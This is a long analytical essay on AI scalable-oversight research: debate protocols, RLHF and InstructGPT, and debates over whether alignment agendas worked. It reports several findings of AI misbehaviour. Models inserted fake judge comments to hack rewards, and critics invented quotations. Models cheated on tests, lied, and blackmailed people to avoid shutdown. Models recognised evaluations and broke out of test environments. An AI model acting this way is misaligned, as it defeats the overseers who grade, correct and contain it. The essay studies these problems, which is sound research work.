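Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. To construct one, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports their answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough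 false assumptions to prove almost anything.

This weakens the theoretical case for debate. The 2018 result, that a judge with limited computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters have enough computing power to check themselves. They believe this may limit iterated amplification too.

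### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

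Under the older rules, Bob had to point to the false step in Alice's argument, so he lost when nobody could locate the flaw. Now he can express doubt by giving low probabilities to many steps, and Alice has to show that a specific one is unreasonable. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't do this reliably, and Bob wins on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can use this strategy with computing power comparable to Alice's.

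The drawback is that some honest arguments also lose. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be true. The whole argument is then about 90% likely to be right. If Bob rates each step at 99%, a barely noticeable difference, the total falls to about 37%. To win, an honest Alice needs a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. In code review, this could mean supplying many tests that together make a bug unlikely, even though no single test is decisive.

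The protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when they are unstable, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe because a false argument still loses, and they need stability only to make the method useful. Its usefulness depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't address. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

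Theorists are still working on new rules for debate, as in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even if every statement is accurate and the judge reaches the right verdict, the debaters still choose what other information to include and how to frame it. They could use these choices to influence the judge on matters that the verdict doesn't cover.

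### Debate and the size of the capability gap

Theorems about debate assume players who play well, but experiments can test what happens when the players are actual language models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the supervised system becomes more capable than its supervisor. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. On this scale, a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time.

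Their models ranged from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, rated 1103, to ChatGPT-4o, rated 1377. The debate experiments used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third chose the winner. More capable models were better judges on three of the datasets, but greater capability hardly helped the debaters. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters.

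They then estimated how well nested oversight would work, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. Against a system 400 points stronger than the first supervisor, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate. It was between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, which involved finding a hidden culprit, spotting backdoors in code and containing an AI in a simulated crisis.

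Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who tosses a coin gets 50%, so debate's 51.7% is less than two percentage points better than guessing. Random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so debate's much higher figure is not evidence that it works better than they do. The figure is also an extrapolation, because a 400-point gap is wider than the 274 points between the weakest and strongest models on their list. Nor does it show that debate fails half the time in practice.

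### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published experiments that are closer to grading a model's work. A proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the main baseline, called open consultancy, the judge sees only the proposer's solution and argument.

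The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so approving everything earns a low score. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy |
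|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

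Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two pairings with no gain. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the smaller gpt-oss model had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of those it gave without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it gave with one, where it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because it rests on only five pairings.

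Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. This helps training because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. On the coding problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not produce the same benefit. The second consultant gave the judge more advocacy but no independent check, which is a reason to doubt that adding agents to a product has the same effect as adding a critic.

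However, the back-and-forth that gives debate its name contributed almost nothing. Judges' verdicts after reading the rebuttals matched their verdicts from the opening statements alone 94–99% of the time. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer. So the method's success came from a single independent critique, much like what CriticGPT gives a human reviewer. The experiment tested how accurately judges grade and did not train any model on the grades.

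### Human judges

Most of these judges were AI models, but debate was meant to help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

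Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change, after people heard from a single adviser who might be defending either answer. Debate evidently helped people correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is still poor on a question with two options. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But the p-value for that difference was 1.0 in their own test, so the result doesn't really support the claim.

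Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. A company that replaced human judges with a model therefore couldn't assume the human results would still apply.

### Training a model with debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, reports the experiment that most resembles the 2018 proposal. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress.

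The same model wrote a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob, usually of no more than 100 words. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, the reward was 0.75 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw Alice's solution without a critique. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with the answer key as the reward.

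Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with RLAIF and 77.3% with the answer key. With RLAIF as the weak baseline, debate has a PGR of about 0.45, although its gain over RLAIF was only about two percentage points.

More importantly, after accuracy peaked under RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With debate, Alice didn't learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method that doesn't deteriorate is worth more than its two-point lead suggests.

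The results also depended heavily on the incentives. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned nothing for agreeing with Alice and rarely did so late in training. In preliminary tests, a ready-made critic that didn't train alongside Alice gave no improvement over RLAIF, and neither did a version that allowed draws. This is fairly direct evidence that telling one agent to act as a sceptic, as Grok 4.20 reportedly does, doesn't have the same effect as rewarding it when it wins.

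Opposed incentives also led Bob to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply in a further round made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead models to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and easier problems. Accuracy rose in that experiment too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

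This experiment uses the mechanism of debate, but its training involves no human judgement, and a program can check the answers to its problems. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits would extend to tasks without such answers. They add that an AI judge from the same family as the debaters may fail in different ways from a person supervising a far more capable system.

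### Whether companies train released models with debate

The DeepMind paper describes a research experiment and doesn't say that Google trained any released Gemini model this way. The xAI and OpenAI material quoted above describes what happens when a user sends a request, not how the companies trained the models. Intelligibberish does call the exchanges between Grok's agents "RL-optimized". That training would be debate in the 2018 sense only if xAI rewarded whichever agent won the argument, but the term could also mean that xAI rewarded the whole team for a correct final answer.

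A company could train a released model with debate without announcing it. Public evidence shows that Google DeepMind has made debate training work on a capable model under controlled conditions. To show that a product depends on debate, a company would have to disclose what each model was rewarded for and who judged the exchange.

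## Arguments that an alignment agenda has been vindicated

When a commercial model does well, people sometimes credit an alignment agenda with the success. Their argument has four premises:

1. The company's training method is an instance of the agenda.
2. The method works.
3. It works because of what the agenda added.
4. Its success is evidence about the hard case that the agenda was meant for.

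All four have to be true. Suppose a researcher proposes a drug for severe pneumonia, and a hospital gives tablets labelled with the drug's name to people with colds and reports that they recovered. Before crediting the drug, someone would have to check that the tablets contained it, that the patients did recover, that they wouldn't have recovered without it, and that recovery from a cold is evidence that the drug treats severe pneumonia.

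There is little public evidence that companies even use debate or amplification, which is the argument's first premise. The argument is much more plausible for RLHF, which companies are known to use.

### InstructGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default in its API, the service developers use to access its models. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022), credits "techniques developed through our alignment research". The same day, Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had announced significant progress on the alignment problem, under the headline *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. The paper behind the announcement, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), lists among its lessons that OpenAI had "validated alignment techniques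 from research in the real world".

The method was RLHF, and about 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings. Paul Christiano, who led the amplification paper, and Jan Leike, who led the recursive reward modelling paper, both worked on it. But it wasn't recursive reward modelling, because no AI assistant helped the contractors judge the model's outputs.

The paper's best-known result is that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion and was trained only to predict text. This comparison did not involve a stronger 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had also trained on demonstrations. People still preferred the smaller model when researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions.

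People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked the InstructGPT models about as much as those who had.

Still, the method worked better for some purposes than others. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic ones. It usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. RLHF had made the models better at doing what users wanted,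 as intended, but this isn't the same as making them safe.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured the separate effects of prompting, demonstrations and comparisons. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples, so part of the original gap came from poor prompting. Training on demonstrations helped more than a good prompt, but that is ordinary supervised learning. RLHF adds learning from comparisons, and InstructGPT, which had this extra training, won 73.4% of the time against the model trained only on demonstrations. The reinforcement learning run used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. The third premise therefore holds as well.

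The fourth is much weaker. Ouyang and colleagues call RLHF an important building block of the 2018 proposals, but acknowledge that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip examples they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible for building a product, but it removed the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

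InstructGPT supports one assumption behind recursive reward modelling, that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from their feedback. If RLHF had failed on everyday requests, that would have been strong evidence against the proposal. But RLHF's success on those requests doesn't show whether people can give good feedback on work they don't understand, even with an assistant's help.

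### Leike's case for optimism

Four years later, Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, made a more careful argument about newer models. He thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable", but he was nervous in early 2025 because companies were greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning, which according to some theories of misalignment would produce deceptive agents with goals of their own. Several early models gave cause for concern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, o3 lied a lot, and most of the models he lists would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike described his worries in an internal Anthropic memo, which he now says "didn't age well".

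Leike's main evidence is a trend in automated audits. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people. The auditor tries to get the target to misbehave, and a third model judges the exchange. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from May. Opus 4.5 did better still in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

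A model might do well on an audit only because it recognises it as a test. Anthropic found that one training dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and removed it. The final model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned. If awareness explained the good scores, one would expect the less aware model to score worse. Leike concludes that test awareness plays a fairly minor part, at least in Anthropic's models.

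Leike was also struck by how simple the fixes were. To deal with agentic misalignment, where a model turns to harmful tactics such as blackmail while doing an assigned task, Anthropic made some supervised training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate of agentic misalignment was "essentially 0". Leike adds in a footnote that training an evil version of Claude would be just as easy. The fixes therefore show that developers can steer current models in whichever direction they choose.

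Leike now reports that models are better aligned, but he doesn't credit the improvement to scalable oversight, which he has worked on since 2018. Someone could easily cite his report as a success for scalable oversight because of that history, but the fixes he describes are standard post-training. Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for "a good chunk of 2025", and he reports little progress on them.

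He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have nothing to improve. If so, the tasks were a poor test, and the disappointing result is only weak evidence against the techniques.

The name fits the audits better than the fixes, because the audits use AI to find misbehaviour that people might miss. However, Leike says researchers can still read and understand what the models write, and that this matters for everything from making training data to measuring progress. He calls this doing alignment "on easy mode".

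### Whether the improvement lasted

Anthropic's later assessments are mostly favourable, though the scores didn't rise with every release. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released but sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, although Anthropic reported "concerning hints" about Opus 4.8's awareness of evaluations. Anthropic rated Mythos 5, from June, roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview.

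That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while adding monitoring and other safeguards.

These incidents are consistent with the audit trend. Suppose a model's rate of serious misbehaviour falls from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 100,000, while people give it a hundred times as many tasks. The number of incidents would still rise tenfold. Each incident may also do more damage if the newer model is more capable and has access to more systems. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that alignment is improving but not fast enough to match the higher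 stakes. Whether "the method works" is true therefore depends on whether it means that models behave better than before or well enough for the jobs they now do.

### What deserves the credit

Other researchers besides Leike had also become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

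Some of their reasons don't favour the alignment agendas. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso says he thinks models learn good and bad from human text in their first stage of training, and then need only a little more training to behave well. For example, he cites an Apollo Research experiment in which a model acting as a trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. The model almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and he concludes that it had been trying to please its managers all along.

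If he is right, most of the credit belongs to text prediction, which companies adopted to make models capable. A language model learns a great deal about human values before anyone applies an alignment method to it. Transformer describes how this surprised people. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn those values, because the dominant approach was trial and error in simulated environments.

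In August 2020, John Wentworth estimated in *Alignment By Default* that there was about a 10% chance AI would turn out aligned if deep learning simply kept improving with more data and computation. He thought this was arguably more likely to work than many deliberate proposals, including the family that amplification belongs to. Well-behaved models fit his scenario at least as well as one in which amplification succeeded.

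Researchers can separate the two explanations by starting from the same pretrained model and adding the agenda's distinctive ingredient to only one copy. OpenAI did this for RLHF when it compared InstructGPT with the model trained on demonstrations. Google DeepMind did it for debate, which it compared with ordinary RLAIF. The successive products in the audit trend differ in many ways, so the trend can't show which ingredient was responsible.

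Garriga-Alonso mentions amplification as something for the future. He writes that people can "probably" realise it by using an aligned model to help supervise and align the next one. This is a fairly confident prediction that the method will work, but he doesn't present today's models as products of it.

### Whether anyone has faced the hard case

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) deals with much of the same evidence as Leike's post, though it was published two months earlier and so isn't a reply. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. He thinks it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person, and he would probably pick Claude.

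Developers can still find out when they have gone wrong, but Hubinger worries that they could lose this ability. If a person can read a record of a model's actions and see the problem, developers can change the training and check again. With a system smarter than its overseers, the problem may be too subtle for them to notice, and they would lose the ground truth that made the earlier fixes possible. Hubinger says this has not happened yet. Researchers want AI help to read some records only because the model did a lot and the records are long, and they can still understand its actions.

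He takes the same view of models that behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. Researchers have seen this happen, but so far the models have often written their bad intentions in their reasoning, where people could find them. He is most concerned about extensive training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence, and could produce an agent that pretends to be aligned to keep its goals. In late 2025 companies had done little training of this kind, so the absence of such agents was little reassurance.

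Barak seems to think the hard case has arrived. He says that AI has "arguably" passed the level where reliable human supervision can keep it safe, and that alignment has kept improving because models can monitor other models. If true, this would be the best available support for the fourth premise. But he presents this as an intuition, and the graphs in his post are deliberately fake.

Part of the disagreement may be about which limit on human supervision has been reached. People can't read everything that millions of AI agents do, which is the problem from 2016. Hubinger is talking about the harder problem from 2018, where a person couldn't judge the work even with enough time. Models that monitor other models have made progress on the first problem. They might also help with the second, but human reviewers can check a sample of the monitors' verdicts today, and they couldn't do that if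 they were unable to judge the work.

Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who credits scalable oversight more directly. He says the basic methods have worked better than he expected, although researchers have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. But he expects "lots of stuff" to start breaking once models are far beyond human ability. Better-than-expected results on today's tasks are a real success for the research programme, but they don't yet show that it can achieve its purpose of overseeing models more capable than humans.

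Some optimists argue that the hard case will never arrive all at once, because if each aligned model helps people align a slightly more capable one, no step has to be very difficult. This is the induction argument from the recursive reward modelling paper. In an online discussion of Hubinger's post, one commenter said the sandwiching experiment had already shown that this step works. But in that experiment, Bowman and colleagues only had people answer questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They didn't train a successor, so the experiment couldn't show whether alignment carries over from one model to the next.

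Leike also hopes that people won't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He argues that if they can build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as they are, they can let it work out the rest. Much of its work would be measurable, for instance by PGR, and human experts could still follow what it was doing.

A commenter on his post replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and even the most routine research involves small judgements, such as which results look worth reporting. Barak also doubts that AI researchers will be a "magic bullet", since companies will use AI for increasingly risky work in the meantime.

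There may be little time to build such a researcher. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano predicts large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow. They would then have to rely on AI to review AI, even if no one had shown this to be reliable.

### A correct forecast and an unproven method

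People also credit an agenda when its authors were right about how AI would develop. In 2016 Christiano urged alignment researchers to take seriously the possibility that very capable AI would come from scaling up existing machine learning, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. He proposed amplification as a way to keep that kind of AI aligned. Companies have since built very capable AI by scaling up deep learning, so his choice of problem looks very good.

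But this success shows only that the forecast was right. A town planner who correctly predicts that the population will double hasn't shown that her design for a new bridge will hold. Her forecast does make the bridge worth testing, since the town will need one. Amplification is likewise more relevant than it would be if AI had come from a very different technology, but no amount of scaling can show whether it works.

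Forecasts also need to be tested one at a time. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. Christiano is happy with much of what he predicted, but says progress has been far faster than he expected.

Hubinger takes credit for a forecast without claiming too much. In early 2023 he and his co-authors argued that training a model purely to predict text was unlikely to make it misaligned. The evidence since then has supported them, and he has lowered his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from this source from 5–10% to 1–5%. He says he never expected most of the danger to come from there, so the evidence hardly changes his view of the remaining danger.

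Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, doesn't regard his own methods as vindicated. In the lectures published in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He may be too pessimistic, but anyone who cites RLHF's commercial success as proof that the larger problem is nearly solved is claiming more for it than he does.

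### How much a label proves

A company's use of an agenda's name may be very weak evidence that the agenda worked, even when it did. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely companies would be to use the name if the agenda had worked than if it hadn't.

Suppose that 30 of 100 agendas worked, and that companies use an agenda's name 90% of the time when it worked and 70% of the time when it didn't, because the name sounds good either way. They would then use the names of 27 successful agendas and 49 unsuccessful ones. Hearing a company use an agenda's name would therefore raise the estimated chance that the agenda worked from 30% to only 27 in 76, or about 36%.

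Suppose there is a demanding test that 60% of the successful agendas pass, but only 10% of the others. For scalable oversight, the test might require people to catch hidden flaws in work they couldn't judge alone. Of the 100 agendas, 18 successful ones and 7 unsuccessful ones would pass, so passing raises the chance of success to 18 in 25, or 72%. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with any others.

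| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the agenda worked | Chance if it didn't | Belief after seeing it | Belief after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses the name | 90% | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| The agenda passes a demanding test | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

More companies using the name would add little evidence. If three of them chose it independently, belief in the agenda would rise from 30% to 48%, still far below where one good test would put it. In practice companies copy one another's vocabulary, so the second and third uses add even less.

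The same reasoning applies to better evidence than labels, including the good behaviour of current models. Hubinger thinks current models would behave roughly this way whether alignment eventually proves easy or very hard, so their behaviour is weak evidence for either view. Garriga-Alonso thinks that if the pessimists were right, heavy reinforcement learning would already have produced much more cheating and some signs of scheming, so the good behaviour is strong evidence against them.

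His position has since become harder to defend. Christiano and Wiblin say that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

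## Arguments that an alignment agenda has failed

Suppose the pneumonia drug gets a bad reputation. Perhaps no hospital ever gave it to anyone, or the factory left out the active ingredient. Perhaps the drug can't kill the bacteria that cause pneumonia. Or perhaps it cures pneumonia, but its widespread use does more harm than good by making other bacteria resistant to treatment. The researcher was wrong about what the drug does only if it can't kill the bacteria that cause pneumonia.

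People who say that an alignment agenda has failed may also mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Failure claim | What would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies never used the method | Descriptions of how they trained their models | Whether the method would work |
| Companies used a version without its distinctive mechanism | A comparison of the training with the proposal | Whether the full version would work |
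| The method cannot work in principle | A proof, or an obstacle that no variation can avoid | Whether research on it did any good |
| The work did harm by speeding up AI | An estimate of what would have happened without it | Whether the method makes AI safer |

If critics say RLHF isn't amplification, they can't also blame amplification for harm done by RLHF. They might fairly blame researchers who promised amplification and delivered RLHF, but amplification could still work.

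### Ngo's account of scalable oversight

Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research (work that makes AI more capable) "lost most of its meaning".

Ngo writes that whatever merits amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling had, they were "immediately decoupled from the engineering work" of the people who proposed them. That work was RLHF, first on simple behaviours in toy environments and later on language models, culminating in InstructGPT. He thinks that someone with good foresight who only wanted more capable models would have done much the same work. For example, Christiano's safety argument for amplification relied heavily on imitation, but the papers all added RLHF to improve performance.

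That example is weaker than it looks, because Christiano and colleagues expected in 2018 that many uses of amplification would train on a reward. But Ngo's main point is right: RLHF is an ingredient of the proposals and has none of their distinctive mechanisms on its own.

Christiano, Irving and Leike defended their RLHF work as groundwork for more advanced kinds of scalable oversight. Ngo writes that the more advanced work more or less "never came". He knows of only two attempts at more principled scalable oversight research at OpenAI, and says neither went very far.

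This claim fits the public evidence about released products. CriticGPT was only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and no company has said that it trained a released model with debate. But the claim is too strong if it also covers research, because Google DeepMind got debate training to work on a capable model in 2026.

Ngo also says that Anthropic handed more and more of the checking of AI to AI itself, instead of designing principled ways for people to verify what AI does. He cites Constitutional AI, then papers on model-written tests, model-assisted red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour) and model-assisted question answering. He suspects that Anthropic now uses AI help too widely and haphazardly to tell reliably whether even its current models are deceiving it.

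This list mixes methods that replace a human judge with methods that help one. The suspicion about deception is also hard to check from outside, and commenters disagreed about it. One pointed to Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, where researchers found a pattern inside the model associated with concealment as it wrote the line that activated an exploit. Another offered to bet $90 against $10 that, in 30 years, people will agree no technique of this era came close to tracking deception reliably. That commenter thought current tools mainly catch a model that is explicitly thinking about deceiving someone.

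Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a more careful version of the worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. One of them is Geoffrey Irving, who led the original debate paper. They argue that giving alignment research to AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything, because much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and people would miss systematic errors. Their argument is about a future plan, not about how well Anthropic can check Claude today.

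Ngo expects scalable oversight to become good enough to create training data for tasks that no program can check, but not good enough to oversee much more capable models. If he is right, the research would succeed commercially but fail at its original purpose. People could eventually test this prediction.

### Marks's reply

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends starting with RLHF in a comment on Ngo's essay. He argues that if researchers had skipped it and debate had seemed to work, they might not have known whether the improvement came from the debate or from the human labels. DeepMind's experiment supports his argument. Debate beat RLAIF by only about two percentage points, and nobody could have measured that difference without also training the simpler RLAIF version.

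But a baseline is useful only if someone later tests the method it was meant to be compared with. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and DeepMind published its debate results seven years later.

Marks accepts much of Ngo's account of the harm. He says he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he ought to change course if those choices made things worse. But he thinks Ngo assumes the benefits were close to zero, and he lists several ways in which the current situation is better than it might have been. He says that current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that they write out a rough version of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. He adds that they are useful for tasks that no program can check, such as investigating how other models behave.

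Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but puts most of this down to luck. Crediting the field's strategy, like crediting an agenda with a product's success, would require some idea of what would have happened without it. Ngo doesn't think anyone can work this out reliably, and he worries that people pick whichever imagined alternative makes their own work look good.

He compares the situation to the years before the First World War, when each government had reasonable-sounding arguments for arming itself. In his analogy, many of the most important parts of the war machine have someone under a banner marked "SAFETY", explaining how their work makes war a little less likely. Marks replies that this applies best to people who want their favourite company to win. He suggests comparing his own work to that of a medic or, more contentiously, an engineer who improves weapons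 targeting to spare civilians, knowing that it will also make the army more effective.

Marks also proposes a test of his motives. If he would be happy for every AI company to read his research, he probably isn't doing it mainly to give Anthropic an advantage. He admits that he has been publishing less, which he calls "maybe a bad sign". Some of the unpublished work applies known techniques in routine ways, and some would reveal details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some would make models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it. Ngo answers that people who work on weapons targeting would have trouble publishing too.

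Unpublished work makes it difficult to show that a company never used a method. Anthropic may have gone well beyond RLHF without outsiders knowing. But supporters can't count work as a success for the agenda if nobody outside the company can examine it.

The two also disagree about whether developers would notice if the approach were failing. Marks describes a plan in which each generation of AI has to avoid taking over and help people make the next generation safe. Ngo objects that no reliable signal shows how close a takeover is, so the plan could seem to be working until it suddenly failed.

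Another commenter, Raemon, questioned the value of solving problems that are already obvious, arguing that companies will fix those anyway to sell their products, so fixing them early may only make the next, more dangerous model arrive sooner. Someone objected in reply that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it without being obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution.

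### How much RLHF sped up AI

Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* why he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. Before then, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. More advanced proposals such as amplification also need such judgements. He hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. Both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

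Christiano doesn't count all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He says such research needs an argument that it addresses important failures. He also thought RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

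Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published the post, found this very hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved. He added that ChatGPT was easy to use and showed the public how good language models had already become. He thought a version trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

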